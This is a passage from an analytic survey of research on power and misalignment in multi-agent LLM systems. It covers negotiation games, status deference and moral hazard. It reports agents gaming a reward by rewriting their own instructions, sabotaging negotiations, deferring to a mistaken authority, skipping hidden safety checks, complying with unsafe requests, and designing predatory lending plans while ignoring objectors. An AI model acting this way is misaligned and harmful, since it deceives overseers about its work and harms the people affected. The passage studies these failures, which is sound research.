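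Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it needs. The company, for example, needs 55 points and gets 35 for a grant of £2 billion, 29 for £1.5 billion and none without a grant. A deal passes if it meets the minimum of at least five of the six parties, including the company and the ministry, which therefore each hold a veto. After 24 turns of discussion, the company makes a final proposal. If that proposal fails, each party normally receives its minimum score.

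The Shapley-Shubik index measures how much voting power such a rule gives each party. Suppose the parties agree to a deal one after another in random order. A party's index is the share of orderings in which its agreement makes the deal pass. An ordinary party is decisive only if it comes fifth, after both veto holders and two of the other three ordinary parties. That happens in 72 of the 720 orderings, so its index is 0.10. The four ordinary parties together account for 0.40, and the two veto holders split the rest, with 0.30 each.

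The index treats the company and the ministry as equals, but only the company can make the final proposal. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, also point out that the agents never vote. The program counts a party as accepting whenever the deal meets its minimum. The ministry therefore can't hold out for more by threatening to refuse, and can only try to persuade the company. Even persuasion may matter little, because when García and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play the company without hearing from the other parties, its deal passed in nine runs out of ten, compared with eight out of ten after a full negotiation. The model could infer enough about what the others wanted from the public description of the game.

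### Greed in the proposer's seat

By default, Abdelnabi and colleagues instructed all six agents to compromise. In other runs they told one or two agents to be greedy, that is, to maximise their own score while still aiming for a deal. They also told one agent to sabotage the negotiation by isolating another party. Either the agent or the experimenters chose the target. All agents in these experiments ran on GPT-4.

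| Group | Final deal passed | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% | |
| Greedy environmental group | 57% | 24 |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 16 |
| Greedy company | 27% | 54 |
| Saboteur that chooses its victim | 63% | 18 |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% | 23 |

A greedy company did more than twice as much harm as a greedy environmental group. With about 20 runs per condition, the 30-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 29 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance.

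The gap also can't be attributed to the veto. A greedy company proposes deals that score well for itself, so it rarely uses its own veto. Its deals fail because they leave too little for the others, and it can propose such deals because it makes the final proposal. Comparing a greedy ministry with a greedy ordinary party would isolate the effect of the veto, but no run had a greedy or sabotaging ministry. The experiment therefore only partly measured how harm varies by role.

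The sabotage figures need a different correction because a deal in those runs had to satisfy all five of the other parties, whereas in the baseline it could leave out any one of the four ordinary parties. This stricter rule may explain some of the drop. Sabotage of an assigned victim worked best when the saboteur wanted the same things as the company and the ministry, so a party without a veto can gain influence by siding with those that have one.

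An agent with a veto can also do harm without intending to. When GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played everyone else, only 50% of final deals passed. GPT-3.5 often miscalculated and proposed deals below its own minimum, which the rules counted as the company refusing its own proposal. GPT-4 sometimes proposed such deals too. In one game with a greedy party, it knowingly proposed a deal worth 49 points, six short of its minimum, to try to win over the remaining parties.

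### What happens if the talks fail

The rules give an agent its veto, but how much it can demand also depends on its alternative, which is what it gets without a deal. A purchasing agent that can turn to three other suppliers loses little by refusing a high price. If there is only one supplier, the agent has the same right to refuse but loses much more by using it.

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) tested buyer and seller agents under different market conditions. Buyers did worse under a monopoly with every model tested. The effect was especially strong in negotiations over a single item. When several items were negotiated, buyers kept some bargaining power because they could turn to substitutes.

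Abdelnabi and colleagues created their saboteur by telling an agent that it would score more without a deal than with any possible deal. An agent with an excellent alternative to a deal may therefore behave much like a malevolent one, even if it does not have the goal of harming the group.

### Similar and unequal valuations

Agents with the same rights can also differ in how much they stand to gain. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this with Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses a quantity and the total determines the price. One can think of two purchasing agents who buy the same good and drive up its price for each other. An agent that values each unit at b and buys x units earns

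x × (b − total quantity bought).

If both agents value a unit at 15 and each responds selfishly to the other, each buys 5 units and earns 25. If each buys only 3.75 units, each earns about 28. Yao and colleagues' agents started at 5 units and reached 3.75 by the fifth round without talking to each other, then returned to selfish play at the end of the game.

Yao and colleagues then gave the two agents different valuations. With a small gap, the agents still bought similar amounts, and the second agent passed up the quantity that would have earned it the most. As the gap grew large, their behavior changed suddenly, and both essentially played their selfish best responses.

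The explanation they offer is that matching the other agent becomes too expensive. If the other agent buys y units, an agent that also buys y instead of its best response gives up

(b − 3y)² / 4.

With y = 3.75, this comes to about 3.5 for an agent with a valuation of 15, but 88 for one with a valuation of 30, which is more than the 84 it earns by matching. But the cost rises smoothly, so it doesn't explain the sudden switch. Yao and colleagues explain the switch by adding a tolerance threshold to their model, but they don't give the threshold's value or the number of runs.

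The switch can change the division of earnings more than the total. Suppose the agents' valuations are 15 and 12. If both buy the equal quantity that maximises their joint earnings, they earn about 27.8 and 17.7. If both play selfishly, they earn 36 and 9. The total hardly changes, but the agent with the lower valuation loses about half of its earnings.

The prompt may also explain much of the agents' restraint. The published example of a cooperative prompt describes how both sides gain by holding back and includes advice to match cooperation and punish exploitation. Without such advice, agents that had to maximise their earnings over several rounds changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

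### When one side has the better model

Two agents can have the same rights and the same alternatives and still get unequal results because one bargains better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. Replacing the buyer with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen 2.5 model raised the average payment by about 1% to 2%. Replacing the seller with one of these models instead lowered it by about 7% to 14%.

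These percentages are measured against the price, so they understate how much of its profit the seller loses. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount was 17.4%. If the wholesale cost were 80% of the retail price, the seller's margin would fall from about 14% of the retail price to less than 3%.

The seller's model probably mattered more because the seller had more to lose. A buyer that pays the full retail price instead of getting 6% off loses only that 6%, while a seller can concede its whole margin. Weak agents sometimes went past even these limits, although either side in two-party bargaining can veto a deal. Qwen 2.5 7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price.

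The agents' ability can also change how much there is to divide. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models realised more of the possible gains from trade and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents of unequal capability in a market for real goods. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

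For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly 12% to 13% of the mean price, which was about $20. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

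The employees with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice. They rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where the middle meant a balanced deal and each end meant a deal unfair to one side. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. But if the two ends stand for the buyer and the seller, ratings from Haiku buyers who overpaid and Haiku sellers who got too little would cancel out in that average. The ranking of whole bundles avoids this problem. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance alone would often produce. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for the better agent.

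## Status: when agents defer to a title

Suppose the company calls one purchasing agent "head of procurement" but gives it no extra rights. It has the same allowance as the others, sees the same figures, and cannot fine anyone or block an order. The title still gives it influence if the other agents believe its statements more readily than one another's. This kind of power depends on the others deferring to it, whereas a king in Borah's commons can empty the pool without anyone's agreement.

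### What extra weight does to a shared estimate

Let five agents estimate next year's price of steel, which will in fact be $100 a unit. Four of them say $100 and the head says $140. Each agent then replaces its own estimate with a weighted average of all five. With equal weights, every estimate counts for a fifth and the group arrives at $108. If everyone gives the head's estimate a weight of one half, and the other four an eighth each, the group arrives at $120. In general,

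shift of the group = weight given to the biased member × that member's error,

so the head moves the group by a fifth of its error in the first case and by half in the second.

Giving the head extra weight can be reasonable. If the five agents are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate average weights each agent in inverse proportion to its error variance. The head should then get half the total weight if its typical error is half that of each other agent. Deference does harm when the title doesn't reflect better knowledge, or when its holder's goal is for the group to answer incorrectly.

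In a longer discussion, the result also depends on whether the head changes its figure. Suppose it stays at $140, while the others average again each round and give it only an equal weight of one fifth. They reach $108 after one round and about $127 after five, and eventually they settle at $140. If they gave the head a weight of one half, they would get there sooner.

### Nine titles in a two-agent discussion

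LLM agents with titles may behave a little like this stubborn head. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss for twelve turns which of two texts was better. One agent was a member of the "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles. The titles represented three types of power described by the psychologists French and Raven. Three stood for formal position (Judge, Foreman, Management), three for personal respect, or "referent" power (Supervisor, Leader, Mentor), and three for expertise (Specialist, Expert, Attorney). The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The question had no definitive right answer, so agreement could not simply mean that both agents had found it.

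The experiment used GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with 80 pairs of texts from one dataset and 60 from another. Choi and colleagues recorded which text the titled agent preferred at turn 2, after it first spoke, and how often the public agent shared that preference at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. With DeepSeek R1 and the first dataset, agreement with the Expert rose from 82.5% at turn 1 to 92.5% at turn 4 and 95% at the end. With GPT-4o it rose from 70% to 76.3%. The table shows the average percentage-point rise between turns 1 and 4 for each type of title, calculated from the published results.

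| Type of title | GPT-4o, first dataset | GPT-4o, second dataset | DeepSeek R1, first dataset | DeepSeek R1, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal position | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Personal respect | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expertise | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that expertise and respect carry more influence than formal position. This holds for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, where the three types are about equal on one dataset and formal position comes out slightly ahead on the other. (DeepSeek R1's agreement on the second dataset started near 90%, which left little room for a rise.)

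Agents without titles also converge when they talk, so a rise in agreement isn't necessarily deference. A second experiment checked this by giving the second speaker a title in conversations between two public agents, with every word left unchanged. With GPT-4o and the first dataset, two public agents agreed on 91.3% of pairs at the start and 98.8% at turn 4. When the second speaker became a Judge, agreement was 53.8% at the start and 62.5% at turn 4. Agreement rose by about the same amount with or without the title, but after the same opening exchange, a Judge sided with the first speaker much less often than a public agent did. With DeepSeek R1, initial agreement dropped less, from 93.8% to 87.5%.

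Choi and colleagues therefore attribute the bias mostly to the titled agent, which sticks to its own view, while the ordinary agent is flexible whoever it talks to. In the steel example, this is the head that gets an ordinary weight but won't change its view. The evidence for this stubbornness is incomplete because the measure uses only the titled agent's choice at turn 2, so it doesn't show whether the agent kept its view for the other ten turns. The titled agent also always spoke second.

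A title increased agreement only when the titled agent preferred one of the two texts. Titled GPT-4o agents scored the texts equally in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the title and the dataset. Agreement fell by more than 30 points by turn 4 in those cases, but rose by about 29 to 36 points when the titled agent had a clear preference.

### Persuading upwards and downwards

Neither agent had much at stake in these discussions. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested harder cases, in which one agent tries to change the other's mind or asks it for something it should refuse. They used 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, or head chef and sous chef, and gave each agent a personal description to match its role. Human raters saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the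 description pairs.

Each persuasion test began with the first two turns of a human dialogue in which one person tries to persuade another. The persuader had higher status in one condition and lower status in the other, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. The compliance test worked the same way with unsafe requests from a standard test set. Each pair of figures below gives the lower-status agent's success rate first, then the higher-status agent's.

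| Model | Persuasion succeeded | Listener complied with unsafe request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5%, 26.6% | 7.0%, 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0%, 30.9% | 8.1%, 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3%, 24.7% | 6.4%, 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9%, 18.5% | 5.8%, 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5%, 23.2% | 6.1%, 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7%, 18.2% | 5.2%, 7.4% |

Status helped the persuader with every model, but less with larger ones. The gap was 6.1 points for the small Llama model and 1.6 for the large one. In a separate comparison within model families, it fell from 4.7 points for Qwen 2.5 7B to 1.8 for the 72B version. (That comparison gives 23.4% and 28.1% for the 7B model, slightly below the figures in the table.)

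It is less clear that larger models also resist unsafe requests from superiors. GPT-4.1 has the widest compliance gap in the table, and GPT-5 complied over 40% more often when the request came from a superior. The comparison within model families shows smaller gaps for larger models, but it lists Llama 3.1 70B's gap as 1.1 points, while the main results list it as 2.1.

When the persuader and the listener swap roles, both change status at once, so we can't tell from the gap whether superiors argue more convincingly or subordinates give in more easily. The judge, GPT-5, also agreed with human raters in only about four cases out of five. Random mistakes would make a real gap look smaller, but the titles in a conversation might also have biased GPT-5 toward judging that the subordinate yielded, which would make the gap look larger.

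Vijjini and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by describing it in the prompt and telling the agents not to show it. With GPT-5, which they describe as the most controllable model, the persuasion gap shrank from 2.5 points to 0.2. But higher-status agents' success rate in persuading lower-status ones also fell, from 18.2% to 1.8%, and the rate in the other direction fell to 1.6%. The gap narrowed because the instruction made the agents almost impossible to persuade, whoever was speaking. In a purchasing group that has to agree on a budget, this could be more harmful than a modest bias towards the head. Qwen 2.5 7B stayed persuadable but kept a gap of 4.4 points.

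### One sentence about an adviser's experience

When a group makes a single yes-or-no decision, even a few points of extra influence can reverse the outcome. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from a simulated medical workflow.

Five agents handle a patient's case in a fixed order. The first adds risk scores to the record, and the second applies clinical guidelines and recommends the correct treatment, plan A. The third, a senior clinician prompted to favour common diagnoses and distrust "paper data", recommends the wrong treatment, plan B. An auditor then checks for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors, and a summariser issues the final plan. In one condition, the auditor's and summariser's prompts include no special information about the clinician. In the other, their prompts describe the clinician as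 highly experienced but also note that authorities can be wrong.

Without the description, the clinician's argument never won, and the group chose plan A in all ten runs. When the description was added, the group chose plan B in all ten runs, although the other agents' prompts contained no instruction to follow the clinician. The auditor, which came after the clinician, also adopted plan B, so its check gave no protection.

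Huang and colleagues call this a deterministic failure. Chance can't plausibly explain the jump from 0 to 10 errors in ten runs, but ten errors out of ten are still compatible with a true error rate of about 70%. Both conditions used the same clinical inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how often the cue would mislead the group on other cases. The jump could also reflect a small change in the clinician's influence rather than a shift from being ignored to being obeyed completely. If the summariser picks the plan with more support, raising the clinician's weight from 45% to 55% would change every decision.

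The auditor also had some reason to trust the clinician, because its own instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, and that description came from the system's designer, not the clinician. The auditor's job excluded new clinical reasoning, so it had little basis for overruling a doctor. A designer who adds such a description to a prompt should expect it to work as an instruction to defer.

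### A guard and a prisoner

In *I Want to Break Free!* (2025), Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues gave a guard agent and a prisoner agent opposed goals. The setting is based on the Stanford Prison Experiment, a controversial 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. The guard has to maintain order and control, while the prisoner's goal is either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard opens and closes the conversation.

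The experiment produced 2,400 conversations with six models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4.1, but only 1,600 were suitable for analysis. In the first version of the paper, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) report that 90.5% of Mistral's conversations and 72.75% of Mixtral's failed because the agents spoke out of turn or swapped roles. After dropping both models, the researchers had 1,200 conversations with Llama 3, Command-r and Orca 2. The figures below come from the 993 of these that were sound. The published version, which adds GPT-4.1, reports the same overall pattern.

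The prisoner's goal had the largest effect on persuasion. Llama 3 prisoners got their extra hour in 65% of conversations but convinced the guard to let them escape in only 3%. In 91% of the escape conversations, they never tried to persuade the guard.

Some prompts described the guard as respectful or abusive and the prisoner as peaceful or rebellious, while others gave neither a personality. The table compares each pairing with the prompts that gave no personalities. The odds cover only conversations in which the prisoner tried to get its way. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, in the share of messages that an automatic classifier rated as toxic.

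| Guard | Prisoner | Odds that the prisoner succeeds | Toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful | Peaceful | 3.1 times as high | −10 |
| Respectful | Rebellious | 1.9 times as high | −2 |
| Abusive | Peaceful | 0.24 times as high | +28 |
| Abusive | Rebellious | 0.22 times as high | +36 |

If a prisoner had a 50% chance with a blank guard, these odds would give it about a 76% chance with a respectful guard if it was peaceful, and an 18% to 19% chance with an abusive guard. The prisoner's manner made little difference to its chance with an abusive guard and did little to calm the guard.

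Campedelli and colleagues also report that a peaceful prisoner makes the guard more toxic, but their design can't establish this. The blank guard was only paired with the blank prisoner, so a regression can't separate the effect of giving the guard a personality from the effect of giving the prisoner one. Comparisons between whole pairings, as in the table, don't have this problem.

Agents instructed to be abusive sent abusive messages, as expected, but toxic messages also appeared when neither agent had a personality. The researchers attribute this to the roles themselves. But the prompt also included a prison setting and a goal of keeping control, and some prompts named the Stanford experiment or warned of toxic language, though neither addition made much difference. Two prisoners arguing over a single hour of yard time would have been a useful comparison, because they would share the setting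 without differing in rank. The guard's influence also doesn't come from its title alone, because it can refuse the prisoner's request within the story, which gives it something like a veto.

### Mistaken authorities and self-interested ones

Only the guard and the prisoner have goals that clearly conflict. Choi and colleagues' agents have nothing to gain from either text, and the senior clinician wants to treat the patient correctly but is wrong. Vijjini and colleagues' conversations are an intermediate case because the persuader and the listener disagree, but neither gains or loses anything from the outcome.

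The clinician's case is still relevant to misalignment. The auditor and the summariser saw only a recommendation and a description of the person making it, so they could not have told this clinician from a malevolent one who submitted the same text. If we assume that a sound clinician would have led the group to plan A every time, the harm from a bad one is 0 points without the description and 100 with it, so the status accounts for all the harm in this case.

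That reasoning applies only if the listeners don't suspect the adviser. Under the theory of cheap talk, they should discount its advice if they know that it earns a commission on plan B. None of these four studies tests whether a title keeps agents from discounting such advice. An agent can also be credible for a better reason than its title. The other players in Werewolf listen to a Seer because the rules let it learn their roles, whereas the word "Expert" in Choi and colleagues' prompts came with no extra knowledge.

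### Why the word "king" made no difference

Replacing "king" with a neutral name in Borah's commons game changed nothing for the two models tested, which seems to conflict with these results. One explanation is that a title matters when agents have to judge claims, but not when the rules fix what each agent can take. The king in the ordinary game makes no claims for the peasants to judge, whereas the auditor in the medical workflow has to decide whom to believe, and the adviser's reputation is one of the few pieces of evidence it has.

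Choi and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because the title in their experiments mainly changed its holder's behaviour, and a royal title could have changed the king's behaviour too. GPT-4o was also the only model the experiments had in common. The version of the game in which the king announces the size of the pool would test the explanation better, since the peasants have to decide how far to trust the announced number. If titles work through belief, calling the king "Agent D" should change how the peasants respond to the same announcement, even if it doesn't change how much the king takes from the same pool.

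## Specialised jobs and place in the workflow

An agent can also have influence without a title if the others depend on its work. Suppose one purchasing agent vets new suppliers for the whole company, and the other four order from its list. It has no extra allowance and no veto. But if it leaves a good supplier off the list, the others never hear of that supplier, and if it adds a bad one without checking, they don't find out until the goods fail to arrive. The vetting agent has less power if the others can easily do without it. If they could look up a supplier's record in a minute, a careless or biased list would do little harm.

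This dependence is a deliberate part of dividing labour, because agents save effort by not repeating or checking one another's work. The lack of checking also gives specialists their power.

### Hidden effort

Moral hazard arises when an agent bears the burden of an effort that others cannot observe and that mostly benefits someone else. The hidden information is what the agent did, whereas in cheap talk it is a fact that the agent knows.

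Suppose that vetting a supplier costs the vetting agent's own department $100 and saves the company $300 on average, which the five departments share equally. The company gains $200 from each check, but the vetting agent's department pays $100 and gets back only $60. In general, a self-interested agent skips an effort that the group would want whenever

its share × the group's gain < its own cost < the group's gain.

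A share above one third would solve the problem for this agent, but the shares have to add up to one, so not everyone can have a large share. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if effort is hidden and a team divides up exactly what it produces, no rule for dividing it will generally get everyone to make the efficient effort. The team needs something else, such as monitoring or penalties. A manager with the right to punish could impose the penalties, but only if it can see who has shirked, as the manager in the Hierarchical Game could.

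*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned Holmström's theory into a game for LLM agents. In the basic version, two agents each pick one of several options in a case of their own. Every option has a visible value, but one is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent must first choose how to use its turn. It can answer an easy question of its own for 0.35 points, or give up 0.10 points to learn the unsafe option in its partner's case and then post a warning. An agent that picks its best safe option earns 0.15, and both agents earn another 0.50 if both do so.

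The table gives the agent's payoff first and its partner's second. It assumes that warnings are truthful, that the agents follow them, and that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly.

| | Partner investigates | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent investigates | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

If the partner investigates, the agent gains 0.05 by investigating too, and this gives the partner another 0.65. If the partner doesn't, the agent loses 0.45 by investigating. A self-interested agent should therefore investigate only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will, and if neither is investigating, neither has a reason to start on its own. Above a price of 0.15, a self-interested agent should never investigate, although both agents would be better off if both did so at any price below 0.30.

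### What the models did

Malenfant tested eighteen models, including several strong ones from 2026. The table covers the most informative cases at the basic price of 0.10. The last column shows how often agents followed the required format throughout.

| Model | Investigated | Both agents chose correctly | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 78% | 100% |
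| OLMo3.1-32B | 59% | 27% | 97% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 22% | 44% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 20% | 69% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 0% | 49% |

Eight of the fourteen open-weight models never succeeded as a pair, but this doesn't show that they were selfish. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so an agent that picked the best-looking option was always wrong, and a program that acted at random (11.7%) beat most of the models. Muse Spark never earned the 0.35 for its own question either, so its failures look more like confusion than self-interest.

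The evidence is clearer for Sol and Opus, which always kept to the format. As the price of investigating rose from 0.15 to 0.30 and then 0.40, Sol's rate of investigating fell from 99% to 70% and then 4%, and Opus's from 87% to 46% and then 13%. Sol in particular kept investigating at prices where a self-interested agent should have stopped, and mostly stopped only once investigating no longer raised the pair's joint payoff. It may have been comparing the two joint outcomes rather than protecting its own payoff.

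In a second experiment, the partner always investigated, and Malenfant varied how much of the team reward went to the agent. A self-interested agent should now investigate if its share exceeds 0.35 plus the price. At a price of 0.10, for example, the threshold is 45% of the reward. Across all prices, Sol never investigated when its share was five percentage points below the threshold and always did when it was five points above. Nemotron investigated in 0% of decisions at the lower share and nearly 100% at the higher one. Opus investigated in 46% of all decisions where doing so left it worse off, and Fable in 98%, although both models answered every test question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, they accepted the loss to keep the partner from choosing the unsafe option.

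Calculating well thus doesn't make an agent diligent, and a model that closely follows its own payoff will skip hidden work as soon as the work no longer raises that payoff. A model's record in one setting also doesn't predict its diligence in another. Fable investigated in only 27% of cases in the first experiment, perhaps because it could not count on its partner.

Larger groups make the problem worse for some models. Malenfant arranged up to ten agents in a ring, where each could investigate only the next agent's case, and gave the team reward only if everyone chose correctly. Opus investigated 90% of the time in pairs, 38% in groups of five and 15% in groups of ten. In a group of ten, a self-interested agent has to be about 98.8% sure that each of the other nine will do its part before investigating is worthwhile. Sol still investigated 96% of the time, but its groups of ten succeeded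 in only 69% of games, because one silent agent makes the whole group fail.

That means any agent in the ring can spoil the result. But they all have the same job, so the game measures the temptation to neglect it rather than the extra harm that one specialist can do.

Rewarding a group for its results may not get the hidden work done either. Malenfant let Muse Spark revise its own instructions over many games to raise its score. The pairs' success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but their rate of investigation fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions were to treat the best-looking option as unsafe and take the next best. When Malenfant removed that pattern from the games, success dropped to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success dropped to zero. A vetting agent could likewise learn to approve well-known suppliers without checking them, and its results would look excellent until one of them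 failed. Muse Spark went back to investigating, and did so every time, when Malenfant credited an investigation only if it led to a better outcome than a replay without it.

### Harm without a misaligned agent

Agents with narrow jobs can also do harm when each works hard at its own job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with an organisation of agents given the same work and running on the same model. Most of the results are for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model.

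Ten of the twelve tasks were consulting jobs modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies for conduct such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. Managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a project manager split a programming job among coding agents. One program was a news recommender that could win more views by spreading misinformation, and the other was a hospital program that could save money by missing cases of sepsis. AI graders scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The programs' scores came from running them on test data.

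On a scale from 0 to 1, the consulting organisations scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. In the two programming tasks, the organisations scored about 0.15 lower than single agents on ethics. Single agents refused more consulting jobs, and a refusal counts as ethical, but about 78% of the ethics gap in consulting remained when Shen and colleagues left refusals out. Human raters who didn't know the source of each proposal also rated the organisations' proposals as less ethical than the single agents' (0.38 against 0.72).

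In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and pointed out that poorer and minority customers were its most profitable borrowers. A single agent refused to target them and proposed products that would improve customers' finances. An organisation of agents proposed finding postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and designing loans that would keep borrowers refinancing. It also recommended keeping records that would help the bank defend the plan to regulators.

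Shen and colleagues trace the gap to how work moved through the organisation. A manager that splits up a task decides which constraints go into each part, and ethical ones often got lost. An agent working only on financial projections then had no reason to ask who would pay the fees. Some agents with broader roles did object, but the others ignored their emails and stopped writing to them. The objections often never reached the director, who could use only what the others passed along. Even an agent with no title or veto could silence an objector, since each agent could choose whom to write to.

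In one run of the news task, 88% of the organisation's top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. One agent had documented the goal of limiting misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked the most suspicious articles first. That ranking would suit a tool that flags articles for review, so the second agent may have misunderstood what the list was for.

The organisations and single agents differ in more than the division of labour. Several agents worked on each organisation's proposals, which were also more specific, and a specific plan can do more damage than a vague one. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank to 0.05 in the consulting jobs and 0.01 in the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap because its single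 agents also scored low. Organisations running on GPT-5 mini often failed to format their emails correctly.

These results complicate measuring harm by role, which compares each group against one whose agents are all aligned. With Opus 4.1, that baseline group was already worse than a single agent, so a role could show little additional harm in an organisation that does a great deal of harm overall. Shen and colleagues also varied how many agents were instructed to ignore ethics. Ethics scores fell as that number rose, but they didn't test in which job such an agent would do the most harm.

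### Chains, hierarchies and groups of equals

Shen and colleagues found that who reported to whom made little difference across 90 randomly generated consultancies. Two other studies found large differences between structures, but hierarchies coped best in one and no better than a simple chain in the other.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, placed one faulty agent in each of six existing systems, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or inserted errors directly into its messages. (This is a different team from the one that built the medical workflow with the senior clinician.)

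Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. Messages got lost, arrived late or out of date, or had part of their content missing or altered. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 tasks, such as administering a website or fixing software.

| Structure | Fall in performance with a faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Success with a faulty message (Zhou and colleagues) |
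|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Flat | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Linear or sequential | 23.7% | 3.3% |

The findings do not conflict, because the studies tested different kinds of hierarchy. In one of the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues studied, two agents debate a question before a judge who decides. If one debater is faulty, the judge still hears the other. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchies to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same subtask. In the hierarchy that Zhou and colleagues tested, one supervisor gave the task to one worker and waited for its evidence. If that message went missing, the supervisor had no other evidence.

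The word "flat" also covers two different arrangements. In one of Huang and colleagues' flat systems, one agent did the work and another asked for improvements, so neither agent offered a second answer. Zhou and colleagues' flat group was their sequential chain with an extra link. In the chain, a worker sent its evidence to a verifier, which passed it to the agent making the decision. The extra link carried a copy of the evidence directly from the worker to the deciding agent, and the faults did not affect this copy.

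In both studies, the groups that coped best were those whose last agent had a second source. The detailed results support this reading. When the worker's evidence got lost on its way to the verifier, the flat group's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of the other two groups. The difference was below 0.7 points when the original request or an earlier observation got lost, for which the flat group had no second path.

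The overall percentages therefore depend on where the faults occurred. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, five of the six kinds of fault affected the worker's evidence, the only place where the flat group had a spare copy. Their scoring also sometimes required the evidence to reach the deciding agent, so a group could give the right answer and still fail. Huang and colleagues' comparison favoured the hierarchies, because both hierarchies worked on all four tasks, while one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, where a faulty agent did the most damage.

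A group can also protect itself by checking the source again. An agent that reports what it has seen has much less power if the others can look for themselves. In the website administration tasks, the agents consulted the site repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs with DeepSeek in which an observation was lost. In 82 of them, an agent later received the data, and 74 of these succeeded. The 28 runs in which no agent later received the data all failed.

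A better model helped little when evidence was lost. In matched runs, switching to the flat structure fixed 19% to 27% of failures, while switching the model fixed at most 4.5%. In Shen and colleagues' consulting jobs, by contrast, a newer model nearly closed the gap and the structure hardly mattered. The difference makes sense because a capable agent can think of an ethical constraint that nobody mentioned, but it can't reconstruct evidence it never received.

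### Agents in series and in parallel

A small calculation shows how much a second source can matter. Suppose three agents each do their work correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they work in series, each builds on the one before, so the result is right only if all three are right, with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. If they work in parallel, each attempts the whole task, and a fourth agent chooses among their answers. If the fourth agent can recognise the right answer, the group fails only when all three are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%.

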